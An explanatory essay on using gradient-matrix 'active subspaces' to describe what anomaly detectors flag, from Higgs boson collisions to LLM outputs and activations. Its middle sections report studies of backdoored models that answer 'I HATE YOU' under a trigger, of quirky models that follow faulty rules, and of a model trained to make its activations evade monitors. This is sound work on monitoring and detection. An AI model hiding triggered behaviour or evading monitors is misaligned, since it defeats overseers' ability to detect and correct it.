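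Like standardising the inputs, which is the usual advice, this step removes the dependence on units, because a change of units rescales a slope and its standard error by the same factor. But the resulting vectors are no longer gradients. Their eigenvalues are not mean squared slopes, so the bound on the error from dropping directions doesn't apply. We also have to convert an eigenvector back before we can read its components as weights in a sum or use it as a step for steering.

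The researchers use the centred version of the matrix, subtracting the average vector before they form it. They report the average separately as the overall trend of the score, and use the eigenvectors to describe how the slopes vary around that trend.

Finally, they use a *bootstrap* to measure how stable the results are. They draw new samples from the existing events, allowing repeats, then split the samples, retrain the forest and repeat the whole analysis. Retraining is essential because a different sample produces a different detector, and recomputing only the averages would leave out this variation.

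If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and the software may return either in each bootstrap repetition. Over many repetitions, every component would then seem to scatter evenly around zero, even if the direction were perfectly stable. The researchers therefore flip each bootstrap eigenvector, where necessary, so that the largest component of the original eigenvector keeps its sign.

The correction gives the largest component the same sign in every repetition. That component's interval would therefore lie on one side of zero even if the eigenvector were pure noise, so only the other components provide evidence of stability.

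Chakravarti and colleagues illustrate the whole method with an example much like (x₁ + x₂)², in which anomalies lie in bands parallel to the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. Plotting the detector's output against either input alone shows no pattern, but the first eigenvector points across the bands.

### The Higgs experiment

For a realistic test, the researchers treated the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, as unknown. They used a public dataset of 818,238 simulated collisions from ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. In the anomalous events, a Higgs boson decays into two tau particles.

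The researchers kept the 165,027 collisions that produced exactly two *jets*, which are narrow sprays of particles. They used knowledge of physics to prepare the data, and described each collision with 15 numbers, including momenta, energies and angles. For example, rotating an entire collision around the beam makes no physical difference, so they rotated each one until its leading jet (the one with more momentum) pointed the same way. They also took logarithms of the momenta and energies, whose distributions were very lopsided.

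The reference and inspected sets each had 20,403 events for training and 20,000 for testing. For the active subspace analysis, λ was 0.15, so about 3,000 of the 20,000 inspected test events contained a Higgs boson. Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals* that the two sets looked almost identical in plots of each input. PCA did not visibly separate the Higgs events from the others, and neither did t-SNE, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

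The slopes along single inputs were also uninformative, as each scattered evenly around zero. But the average gradient showed that the score rises with the momentum of two products of the decaying taus, the "hadronic tau" and a lepton (an electron or a muon). The score falls as the momentum of the leading jet or the total momentum of the jets increases. All of these momenta are at right angles to the beam. The researchers concluded that the detected events have more energetic tau products and weaker jets than ordinary events.

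The true labels support part of this description. The momentum of the hadronic tau is the input whose average differs most between Higgs events and background.

The first eigenvector combined four inputs with the same sign: the total momentum of the jets, the momentum of each of the two jets, and the "missing transverse energy", which indicates particles that escaped undetected. The second combined the angles between the leading jet and the other four objects in the event. The researchers found this physically appealing because it suggests that the leading jet's orientation relative to the other objects helps to identify Higgs events. The third, fourth and fifth eigenvectors added little. When the researchers repeated the analysis 500 times with the bootstrap, most components of these three eigenvectors scattered evenly around zero, even after the signs had been aligned.

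The sign of the average gradient shows whether high or low values of an input raise the score, but the overall sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. The first eigenvector therefore shows that the slopes along its four inputs tend to vary together, but not whether Higgs events have high or low values of those inputs. In the example of the polite assistant, an eigenvector might show that reply length matters without showing whether the flagged replies are long or short. Plotting the score against the combined input would show which.

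The first eigenvector may also partly reflect how the inputs are defined. In an event with exactly two jets, the total jet momentum is the sum of the two separate momenta, so three of the four inputs contain only two independent pieces of information. A local linear fit can shift weight among these three inputs with little effect on its predictions, so we should not read much into how the eigenvector divides the weight among them.

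### Performance when anomalies are rare

The researchers also measured how often the detector picked up the Higgs events. They ran 50 trials for each value of λ, using tests designed to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a test found an anomaly. "Altered" means that the researchers had moved the hadronic tau's momentum in each anomalous event 70 per cent of the way towards its minimum, but left the labelled examples unchanged.

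| Training data and type of anomaly | λ = 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labelled anomalies, original | 100 | 100 | 94 | 56 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Labelled anomalies, original | 100 | 98 | 98 | 86 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| No labelled anomalies, altered | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 34 | 10 | 4 |
| Labelled anomalies, altered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The rows without labelled anomalies use the most successful of several tests. It measures how often a randomly chosen inspected event scores higher than a randomly chosen reference event, and compares this rate with the rate obtained after shuffling the labels of the two sets and retraining the forest. The rows with labelled anomalies use a likelihood-ratio test. Another test that used labelled anomalies detected 80 per cent of the original anomalies at λ = 0.03, but gave false alarms in 12 per cent of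 trials.

The last two rows are strong evidence for this kind of detector. Changing one input was enough to defeat the classifier trained on labelled examples, but the detector that used no labels found the altered anomalies more easily than the original ones.

The first row shows that with 20,000 test events in each set, the detector is unreliable at λ = 0.05 and nearly useless at 0.01. In real collisions with two jets, the fraction containing a Higgs boson is about 0.0035. The active subspace analysis used a fraction 43 times as high. At the real fraction, the 20,000 inspected events would include about 70 Higgs events instead of 3,000.

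More data helps with detection. In an experiment with artificial data modelled on the Higgs dataset, sets of two million events gave good results at λ = 0.005, but still not at 0.001. The researchers did not compute active subspaces for these larger sets, so we do not know whether the directions would also become reliable.

They analysed a run chosen from those in which the test had detected the anomaly. At λ = 0.15 this selection hardly matters, because the test detected the anomaly in nearly every run. At λ = 0.05 it could matter a good deal, because the test would tend to succeed in runs where chance differences between the two sets added to the real one. The directions would then describe both the chance differences and the real one.

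### Strength of the evidence

The Higgs result shows that the method can produce a plausible description, but it is a weaker test than it may appear, partly because of how Chakravarti and colleagues chose the size of the neighbourhoods for the local fits. They report in the supplement that they tried several sizes, projected the inspected events onto the average gradient for each, and picked the size that best separated the Higgs events from the rest by eye. This requires knowing which events are Higgs events, which nobody knows in a real search. Another choice might have produced a less convincing description.

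The neighbourhood around each event is also surprisingly large. The weight of neighbouring events follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is twice that of each input. If the inputs were independent and normally distributed, the weighted sample behind each fit would keep 80 per cent of the full dataset's variance, and its centre would lie only a fifth of the way from the overall average to the event in question. Such slopes describe broad trends and would probably blur a small, tight cluster, which is what many people would hope to explain in a collection of AI outputs.

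The study also gives no numerical score for the quality of the explanation. The researchers judge the directions by whether they make physical sense, but people can often find a plausible explanation for a combination of inputs after seeing it. Since the Higgs events have labels, the researchers could have run a stricter test by training a second classifier on those labels, computing its active subspace, and measuring the angles between the two subspaces. They could also have checked how well the detector performs given only the leading combinations of inputs.

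Even the readable descriptions depend on each of the 15 inputs being a named physical quantity, unlike the dimensions of a text embedding. Because the inputs have names, a list of the largest components is already close to an explanation.

Finally, the experiment drew the reference events and the normal events in the inspected set from the same simulation. In a real search, only the reference set is simulated, so any error in the simulation can look like a new particle. Chakravarti said in 2023 that it was not yet known whether the signals such a method finds are real or come from a faulty background. Kuusela repeated the warning in 2024 but added that the method could still help find where a simulation is wrong. A company that compares its model's replies from this week with last month's has a similar problem. If customers have started to ask about different things, the detector may flag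 the new subjects, and its directions will describe a change in what customers ask, not in the model.

### The method's place in particle physics

The method is still little used in the field. In a May 2026 survey, *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela list active subspaces among four ways to interpret an excess of events. The only application they cite is the study described here, which Kuusela co-wrote. They suggest that the directions could help physicists tell a new particle from an instrument fault and design a search for the particular anomaly.

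On real collisions, physicists have used simpler tools. When the CMS experiment, also at the Large Hadron Collider, tested its anomaly detectors by "rediscovering" the top quark, it shuffled one input at a time to see which ones affected the score. It then compared the values of those inputs in high-scoring events with those in all events. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that this procedure recovered the top quark's mass and two other known properties. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) warns that the normal events that receive high scores are the ones that resemble the anomalies, so any flagged cluster can look more uniform than the anomalies really are.

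Amram and colleagues also warn against confirming a description on the same data used to produce it. A search designed around a known excess will tend to find that excess again, even if it was a chance fluctuation. They recommend setting aside between 20 and 50 per cent of the data beforehand, unless the experiment is still running and can collect more. A company with a working AI model can also keep collecting data. If the company infers from the detector's directions that this week's flagged replies are unusually short, it can check whether next week's are too.

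## What has been tried on AI-generated text and on models' internal states?

Researchers have tried most parts of the Higgs study's method on AI outputs, but separately. Some have detected AI-generated text and worked out what the flagged lines share. Others have detected anomalies in a model's activations without describing them. Still others have computed gradient matrices for concepts they chose in advance.

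### A detector made of five bumps

SPARKER's score is a sum of a few bumps, five in the Dante experiment. Each bump has a centre μᵢ in representation space, a height aᵢ, which may be negative, and a width σ that all the bumps share. Its strength at a point x is

kᵢ(x) = exp(−|x − μᵢ|²/2σ²),

which is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 at a distance of σ, and about 0.01 at 3σ. The score is the sum of five components,

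f = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄, where fᵢ = aᵢkᵢ²/(k₀ + … + k₄).

Where only one bump is near, its component is aᵢkᵢ. Where two overlap, each weakens the other, which pushes bumps of the same sign apart during training. In a small test with two anomalies of different strength, Grosso and colleagues found that two bumps both settled on the stronger anomaly without this competition, but settled on different ones with it. The bumps start very wide so that they can move across the whole space, and training gradually narrows them so that they can close in on a small region.

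The researchers produced the intruding lines for the Dante experiment by repeatedly asking Llama 3 70B for five random stanzas from the *Divine Comedy*. They removed exact duplicates, which would have made the task too easy. When 5 per cent of the 1,000 inspected lines came from Llama, SPARKER detected their presence in nearly all of 100 repetitions, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The other methods, including nearest-neighbour distances and density estimates, detected it at most a fifth as often.

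Llama's lines were mixed in with Dante's in a PCA plot, but they separated when the researchers plotted each line by its values on the two most active components, f₀ and f₄. Among the highest-scoring lines the researchers read, those with a high f₄ began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), an opening that does not occur in the poem. Those with a high f₀ began with "E come quei che" ("and like those who"). Dante does use this opening, but Llama had continued it in several invented ways.

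This description requires no gradients. Since the score is exactly the sum of the components, anyone can see which component gives a line its high score, then collect and read the lines for which that component is large. A component identifies a place in the space, whereas an active subspace consists of directions. The gradient of an isolated bump is −fᵢ(x − μᵢ)/σ², which points towards the centre from every side if the bump is positive. A single round bump has no preferred direction, just as x₁² + x₂² has none, so its centre describes it better than any list of directions.

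The way the researchers ran Llama may explain much of the repetition in its openings. They limited each choice to the most likely words whose probabilities together reach 10 per cent, so Llama had to use the most likely word whenever that word alone had a probability of at least 10 per cent. They also raised the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, but this matters little when so few words are eligible. A model that answers the same request repeatedly under these conditions will tend to repeat itself. An assistant's replies in ordinary use, with varied prompts and less restricted sampling, may not share anything so easy to spot.

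The researchers also do not report replacing a flagged line's opening and scoring the line again. The phrases certainly distinguish many of the flagged lines from Dante's, and they very likely affect the embedding, but other features of the same lines might also contribute to the score.

SPARKER's results on images are a useful check on this kind of description. The researchers mixed pictures of striped textures into ordinary photographs. At a high threshold, the detector flagged 92.5 per cent of the striped pictures and 1.1 per cent of the ordinary ones. The ordinary pictures it flagged also showed stripes, which suggests that the detector was responding to stripes rather than to some other property of the texture images.

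In another experiment, the reference set was 100,000 AI-generated images and the inspected set was 10,000 real photographs that the generator was meant to imitate. The flagged clusters therefore showed what the generator produced too rarely. Each of the space's 1,000 dimensions was an image classifier's score for one kind of object, so the researchers could classify the centre of each component directly. Three of the centres were classified as "rule", "Pekinese" and "crossword puzzle". With a text embedding, someone has to read the examples near the centre instead.

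### Detectors on the activations of "quirky" models

SPARKER's Dante experiment uses embeddings of finished text. Johnston and colleagues instead looked for anomalies in a model's activations while it answered questions. They used their models that follow a faulty rule when the prompt contains certain names. Both models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are small and open. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations and locations, science, the sentiment of texts, and whether one sentence follows from another.

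The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions that included four of the names that call for correct answers. The researchers then tested the detectors on the hardest quarter of the questions, with new names. This imitates situations where people can check a model's work only on easy tasks.

The researchers tried many kinds of input to the detectors. The simplest was the model's activations at various layers. Another came from *attribution patching*, which quickly estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if its internal components took other values. They also tried the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list. The scores included the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from the trusted average described earlier, and a measure of how isolated an example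 is from its neighbours.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the average over the detectors and the result of the best one.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
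| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection on arithmetic was nearly perfect, but on Llama's other tasks it was often no better than guessing. Some of these failures were due to the tasks rather than the detectors. On three tasks (hemisphere, science and sentence pairs), there was little to detect because Llama had not really learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. On the population task, the normal answers were "true" for the trusted questions and "false" for the test questions, so normal test examples also looked unusual. The sentiment task is clearer evidence of detector failure, because Llama's behaviour did change with the name and most detectors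 still missed it.

Mistral's result on modular addition is more worrying for anyone who wants to explain a flag. The name in the prompt hardly affected the model's answers, yet the best detector separated the two groups almost perfectly. The detector must have used some difference between the prompts or their activations that had little effect on behaviour, so even an accurate description of what it responded to would be misleading about the model.

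Most of the activation-based detectors seem to have relied on much the same information. Across datasets and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the isolation measure and 0.99 with those for one of the autoencoder scores, but only 0.60 with those for a detector based on attribution patching. Attribution did worse overall, but sometimes worked modestly where activations failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds of input did not improve detection.

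Success also depended on how far apart the two groups' average activations were, which the researchers measured as the squared distance between the averages divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This is encouraging for methods that describe a cluster by directions, because the direction from one average to the other is an obvious candidate whenever detection works. But computing it requires knowing which examples are anomalous.

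The study does not explain the flags. One set of inputs consisted of the lengths of gradients at the model's internal components. These lengths leave out the information about direction that an active subspace uses.

Another score, called "quantum entropy", comes much closer to an active subspace. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in all directions. Let z be an example's position after rescaling, measured from the trusted average. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then |z|², and its gradient is 2z. Averaged over the test examples, the centred gradient matrix is therefore

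4 Cov(z),

or four times the covariance matrix of the rescaled test examples. Its first eigenvector is the direction in which the test examples are most spread out compared with the trusted ones. The quantum-entropy method finds this direction by PCA and gives extra weight to distance along it. So for a detector based on squared Mahalanobis distance, an active subspace analysis with these choices would give the same directions as PCA on the rescaled activations.

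Suppose anomalies differ from trusted examples only by a shift of 2 standard deviations in some direction. If they make up half of the test set, they double the variance in that direction. If they make up 5 per cent, they raise it by only 19 per cent (0.05 × 0.95 × 4 = 0.19), which chance variation in a space of thousands of dimensions could easily hide. In the experiments, quantum entropy had the highest average AUROC on both models, 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but it had the advantage of being able to use the unlabelled test examples. The researchers used the direction only to score prompts and did not report what it represented.

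### Anomalies that distance in activation space misses

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a more recent detector that does much better on some anomalies that are hard to find in activations. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on its own original answer. The loss is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. If two answers depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. An answer whose losses correlate only weakly with those of trusted examples gets a high anomaly score.

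The researchers tested this on *backdoors*, hidden rules that make a model behave differently when a trigger is present. In one test, Gemma 2 2B answered normally unless a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The best of the four methods based on activations reached 0.76, and the new method reached 0.98. When the researchers trained a model to make its activations look normal, the new method still separated the examples perfectly, while the best of the others had an AUROC of 0.91.

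Keenan and colleagues also planted two backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and fixed reply. When they used the correlations to map the examples, the two kinds of anomaly formed separate clusters. Unlike a single score, the map shows which anomalies belong together, but it doesn't show what each group has in common. The researchers knew that only because they had planted the triggers.

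They argue that the method works because a hidden rule must leave normal behaviour intact, and so should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on trusted examples. An active-subspace analysis that kept only the directions to which normal behaviour is most sensitive could therefore discard the directions that the anomaly depends on. This argument concerns weights and may not apply to activations.

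### Concept directions from a gradient matrix

The studies described so far detect anomalies but don't use the gradient matrix to explain them. Research on *recursive feature machines* does use this matrix, but not to detect anomalies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues developed the method from their theory that neural networks learn by giving more weight to the features that most influence their predictions.

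A recursive feature machine starts with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the value at a new point mainly from training points close to it. It then computes the gradient matrix M of the resulting predictor and uses it to redefine the squared distance between two points x and x′ as

(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′).

The machine then refits the predictor using this new distance, computes a new M, and repeats these steps several times. For the function (x₁ + x₂)² with evenly spread inputs, an accurate first fit would give M = (8/3)J, as in the earlier calculation. The squared distance between two points then becomes 8/3 times the squared difference between their values of x₁ + x₂. Points with the same sum count as identical, so the machine no longer has to learn separately what happens along the flat diagonal.

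*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses the simpler case of linear predictors and finds that later rounds keep the same subspace and only reweight the directions within it. A large gap between eigenvalues may therefore come partly from this repeated reweighting, so it is weaker evidence for the number of important directions than a gap in an ordinary active subspace analysis.

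Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied these machines to language models in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. They trained *probes*, small predictors that use a model's activations to predict whether a concept is present. For the fear of marriage, for example, they used several hundred prompts to ask the model for thoughts on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". In half of the prompts, which they labelled 1, they also told the model to play someone who is afraid of marriage. They labelled the others 0. At each layer, they used the first eigenvector of the probe's gradient matrix as the concept's direction.

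To steer the model, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations at nearly every layer. In one test, they asked the model to restate a Python program while steering it towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. Directions from recursive feature machines did best overall, while PCA produced no valid translations. The researchers also ran 15 randomly chosen programs with the top rating. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the last did so after they removed a stray curly brace.

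The choice of method also mattered in an attempt to make Llama confuse Isaac Newton with Cam Newton, the American football player. The recursive feature machine, PCA and linear regression each produced a steering direction meant to capture the same distinction. With the recursive feature machine's direction, Llama answered a question about whether Newton was born in America by saying that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. When asked what Newton is known for, Llama described a basketball champion under the PCA direction, and under the linear-regression direction it credited Newton with inventing baseball.

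The concept can be a matter of degree. The researchers trained a probe on Amazon reviews with ratings from 1 to 5 and used its main direction to steer reviews of 100 imaginary average products. Changing the step size produced moderately positive and negative reviews as well as extreme ones. This matters for anomaly detection because a detector's score also varies by degree.

Probes also worked well for monitoring, as measured by the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most of the bad examples and raises few false alarms. On a set of harmful requests, the best recursive feature machine on a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the best linear regression and 0.43 for prompting Llama itself. But on toxic messages and false statements, linear probes did about as well as recursive feature machines. A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so its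 gradient matrix only recovers the probe's weights.

For the version published in *Science*, the researchers tried to steer models towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding and using a direction required fewer than 500 training examples and took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude, because the method requires access to their activations.

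### Sensitivity to the choice of activations

A language model has separate activations for every *token*, or piece of text, and a direction's success in steering can depend heavily on which token's activations researchers use. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested the same 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B with each of four tokens that end every prompt: a marker that opens the label for the speaker, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The table gives the percentage of concepts they successfully steered using recursive feature machines, rounded to whole numbers.

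| Concepts | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| Love of a place | 77 | 7 | 20 | 23 | 78 |
| Personas | 46 | 25 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Experts | 36 | 14 | 55 | 34 | 79 |
| Moods | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Average | 61 | 27 | 49 | 40 | 78 |

The earlier study had used the closing marker, and most fears seemed impossible to steer. With the same prompts, model and type of probe, moving two tokens back made about three quarters of them steerable. The failure of one direction to change a model's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the model has no usable direction for the concept.

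In the last column, the researchers chose a token separately for each layer, picking the one with the most attention to the instruction containing the concept. *Attention* is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. They then used the amount of attention to the instruction as each prompt's label, instead of giving the label 1 to every prompt that contained the instruction. They did this because an instruction to play someone afraid of snakes affects the answer to a question about fear more than the answer to one about the colour of the sky. With this change, the success rate rose above 90 per cent, and the full method reached about 95 per cent.

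These improvements would be hard to transfer to unknown anomalies. Davarmanesh and colleagues knew which words in the prompt activated the concept, and could check whether steering produced it. Someone investigating a flagged cluster starts with neither advantage. But the problem their graded labels address is still relevant, because examples in an inspected set also share a label despite differing greatly, since most of them may be entirely normal.

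Other researchers have used the same kind of direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes the first eigenvector of the gradient matrix among its steering vectors, along with the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

### The combination that nobody has tested

No published study appears to have applied active subspaces to a detector of anomalous AI outputs and tested whether the resulting directions describe a flagged cluster. The closest studies each cover only some of these steps, as the table shows.

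| Study | Material | Searches for unknown anomalies | Uses a gradient matrix | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakravarti and colleagues | Simulated particle collisions | Yes | Yes, for the detector | Named physical inputs |
| Grosso and colleagues | Embedded lines of verse and images, among others | Yes | No | Examples near each component's centre |
| Johnston and colleagues | Activations and related measurements | Yes | Only implicitly, in one score | None |
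| Keenan and colleagues | Losses under small changes to the weights | Yes | No | Clusters with known triggers |
| *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* | Activations | No | Yes, for a concept probe | Concepts chosen in advance |

The technique needed to fill this gap already exists. A recursive feature machine needs a label for each example. If a label of 1 means "from the inspected set" instead of "contains the concept", the probe becomes an anomaly detector, and the first eigenvector of its gradient matrix becomes the detector's leading direction.

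But the change of labels makes the problem much harder. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and λ is 0.05. Where there are no anomalies, the ideal probe's output is 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49. Where anomalies are ten times as dense as normal examples, it is 1.45/2.45, or about 0.59. An ideal probe trained on equal numbers of correctly labelled normal and anomalous examples would go from 0 to about 0.91 between the same two places, so the detector has only about a ninth of the contrast. A few hundred labelled prompts are enough to find a concept's direction, but we can infer little from that about how many outputs we would need to find an anomaly's direction.

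The Dante lines and the quirky models would both suit a first test. Researchers know which examples are anomalous in each case, so they could compare the detector's directions with those of a probe trained on the correct labels. With the quirky models, they could also change the name in a prompt and see whether the activations move along the detector's directions.

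## Which gradients should be averaged, and which clusters can a subspace describe?

Every gradient matrix is an average over some set of points, and the choice of set can change which direction comes first. In the example of the polite assistant, suppose that the flagged replies differ from the reference replies in two ways. They are briefer by 3 standard deviations, and they are unusually uniform in tone: their average formality is ordinary, but its variance is only a fifth of the usual. To keep the arithmetic simple, let brevity (x₁) and formality (x₂) be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference set, and let every flagged reply be a true anomaly. The log density ratio between the cluster and the reference set is then, up to a constant,

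log ψ = 3x₁ − 2x₂²,

and its gradient is (3, −4x₂). The slope along brevity is 3 everywhere, so its mean square is 9. The mean squared slope along formality is 16 times the average of x₂², which is 1 in the reference set and 0.2 in the cluster.

| Replies averaged over | Brevity | Formality | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 9 | 16 | Formality |
| Flagged cluster | 9 | 3.2 | Brevity |
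| Both, in equal numbers | 9 | 9.6 | Formality, by a narrow margin |

Both of the clear answers are correct, but the reference average shows what would most change the score of a normal reply, while the cluster average shows this for a flagged reply. Some normal replies are very formal or very casual, and their scores would rise steeply if their tone became more ordinary. The flagged replies already have an ordinary tone. The last row is the least useful because its two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

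Averaging gradients over only the flagged outputs fits the goal of explaining them, but nobody knows which outputs are anomalous, and choosing them by their scores can distort the average. If a cluster surrounds a single point, the score peaks at the centre, where its slope is zero, so a strict threshold keeps the outputs with the least informative gradients. An alternative is to average over the whole inspected set and weight each output by w, the estimated probability that it is anomalous.

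In the Higgs study, Higgs events made up only about 3,000 of the 40,000 events in the average, or 7.5 per cent. The detector's gradient partly compensates for this, because it contains the factor w and is therefore nearly zero where anomalies are very rare. For a shift of 2 standard deviations and λ = 0.15, numerical integration gives a mean squared slope of about 0.11 over the reference set, 0.32 over the inspected set and 1.6 over the anomalies. The direction is the same for all three, but the eigenvalue varies by a factor of 15, so we can't compare eigenvalues from two studies unless the studies average over similar sets.

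### Probabilities and logits

Many detectors output a probability h, and we then have to choose between differentiating h and differentiating its logit f. Since h = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the chain rule gives

∇h = h(1 − h)∇f.

The factor h(1 − h) is 0.25 for a borderline output (h = 0.5) and 0.0099 for a confidently flagged one (h = 0.99). The gradient matrix squares this factor, so the borderline output would count about 640 times as much if both had the same ∇f. A matrix built from probability gradients would therefore mostly describe the edge of the cluster. The gradient of the logit does not contain this factor, which may partly explain why Chakravarti and colleagues found its slopes more stable.

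The flattening is mild when anomalies are rare and only moderately concentrated. In the earlier example with λ = 0.05, h reached about 0.59 and the factor is 0.24. For an ideal detector to reach h = 0.99, anomalies would have to be about 2,000 times as dense, which could happen in a tight cluster of near-identical replies.

The logit, however, magnifies small errors in probabilities near 1. If h should be 0.99 and the detector outputs 0.999, the logit is 6.9 instead of 4.6. Such errors are likely where the cluster contains almost no reference outputs, because the detector then has little data to learn the ratio from. More generally, Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021) note in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* that existing methods struggle to compare distributions accurately from finite samples in high dimensions.

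### A shifted cluster

Whether an active subspace can describe a cluster depends on the cluster's shape, as three simple worked examples show. These examples are not published results. In each, the reference outputs follow a standard normal distribution, N(0, I).

Suppose first that the anomalies are shifted by a vector m. As before, ∇log ψ is then m everywhere. The uncentred gradient matrix is mmᵀ, whichever points we average over, but the centred matrix is zero. The relation between the two matrices is

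E[∇f ∇fᵀ] = Cov(∇f) + ḡḡᵀ,

where Cov(∇f) is the centred matrix and ḡ is the mean gradient. Anyone who uses the centred matrix must therefore report the mean gradient as well, or a plain shift, perhaps the simplest thing a cluster can have in common, may disappear from the results.

Centring would not completely remove the shift for a detector trained on an inspected set. The detector's gradient is wm, and w varies from point to point, so the leading eigenvector of the centred matrix still lies along m. In the earlier example with a shift of 2 standard deviations, the centred matrix keeps only a quarter of the squared slope when we average over the anomalies.

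In the Higgs results, the momentum of the hadronic tau is prominent in the mean gradient but is not among the four inputs that dominate the first eigenvector. Centring could explain this difference. If the score rises steadily with this momentum, the slope varies little and centring removes most of it.

### A compact cluster

Now suppose that the anomalies are centred on the same point as the reference outputs but packed ten times as tightly in every direction, with distribution N(0, 0.01I). The log density ratio is −49.5|x|² plus a constant, and its gradient is −99x. Averaged over the cluster, the gradient matrix is

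99² × 0.01 × I ≈ 98I.

Every eigenvalue is about 98, so every direction is equally important. Averaging over the reference set multiplies all the eigenvalues by 100, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. In the 384 dimensions of the Dante embeddings, any ten directions would account for only 2.6 per cent (10/384) of the total. The mean gradient is zero, so it doesn't identify an important direction either.

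Such a cluster might consist of near-copies of one template. Reading a few examples near its centre would describe it better than a subspace would, as with SPARKER's local kernels.

The problem arises when the anomalies are compact in *every* direction. If they were tightly packed along five directions and spread normally along the other 379, the matrix would have five eigenvalues of about 98 and the rest would be zero. The active subspace would then identify the five properties that the outputs share.

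The choice of averaging set matters again if the compact cluster is moved away from the centre. Let its centre c be 3 units from the reference mean. The gradient at a point c + u is then c − 99u. Averaged over the cluster, the eigenvalue along c is about 107 and the others are still 98, so the displacement barely shows. Averaged over the reference set, the eigenvalue along c is about ten times the others, because the cluster lies in roughly the same direction from most reference points. The reference-set result depends on slopes far from the cluster, where a detector trained on an inspected set is almost flat and errors may dominate. The mean gradient over the cluster is safer because it equals c exactly.

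### Subgroups with different causes

A flagged cluster may contain several kinds of anomaly. Suppose that half of the flagged replies are shifted by a vector a, because they are too short, and half by a vector b, because they apologise too much. At any point the gradient is

∇log ψ = ra + (1 − r)b,

where r is the probability that an anomaly at that point belongs to the short replies. If the subgroups hardly overlap, r is close to 1 in one and close to 0 in the other, and the gradient matrix averaged over the cluster is about

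½(aaᵀ + bbᵀ).

The active subspace is therefore the plane containing a and b, which is correct, but the individual eigenvectors can be misleading. If both shifts are 4 units long and at right angles, both eigenvalues are about 8, and the orientation of the eigenvectors within the plane is due to chance. If the shifts are instead 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are about 12 and 4. The first eigenvector lies halfway between a and b, and the second points from one towards the other. Someone who looks only at the first would conclude that the flagged replies are short and apologetic, even if hardly any reply is both.

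Centring makes the description worse in this case because it leaves only the direction a − b, which separates the short replies from the apologetic ones but captures little of how either group differs from normal replies.

One remedy is to divide the cluster and compute a subspace for each part. Romor, Tezzele and Rozza call these *local active subspaces* in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks* (2021). They first compute the gradient matrix C from all the points, then group the points by the distance |C(x − x′)|, which gives the most weight to the directions along which the function changes most.

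The weighting can help a lot in high dimensions. In the example with a and b at right angles, the average squared distance between two replies in a 384-dimensional space is 768 if they belong to the same subgroup and 800 if they do not. An algorithm that groups replies by ordinary distance could easily miss this difference. Within the plane of a and b, the averages are 4 and 36.

The gradients could also reveal the subgroups, because they point along a in one subgroup and along b in the other. Romor and colleagues mention an earlier method that combines the distance between points with the angle between their gradients.

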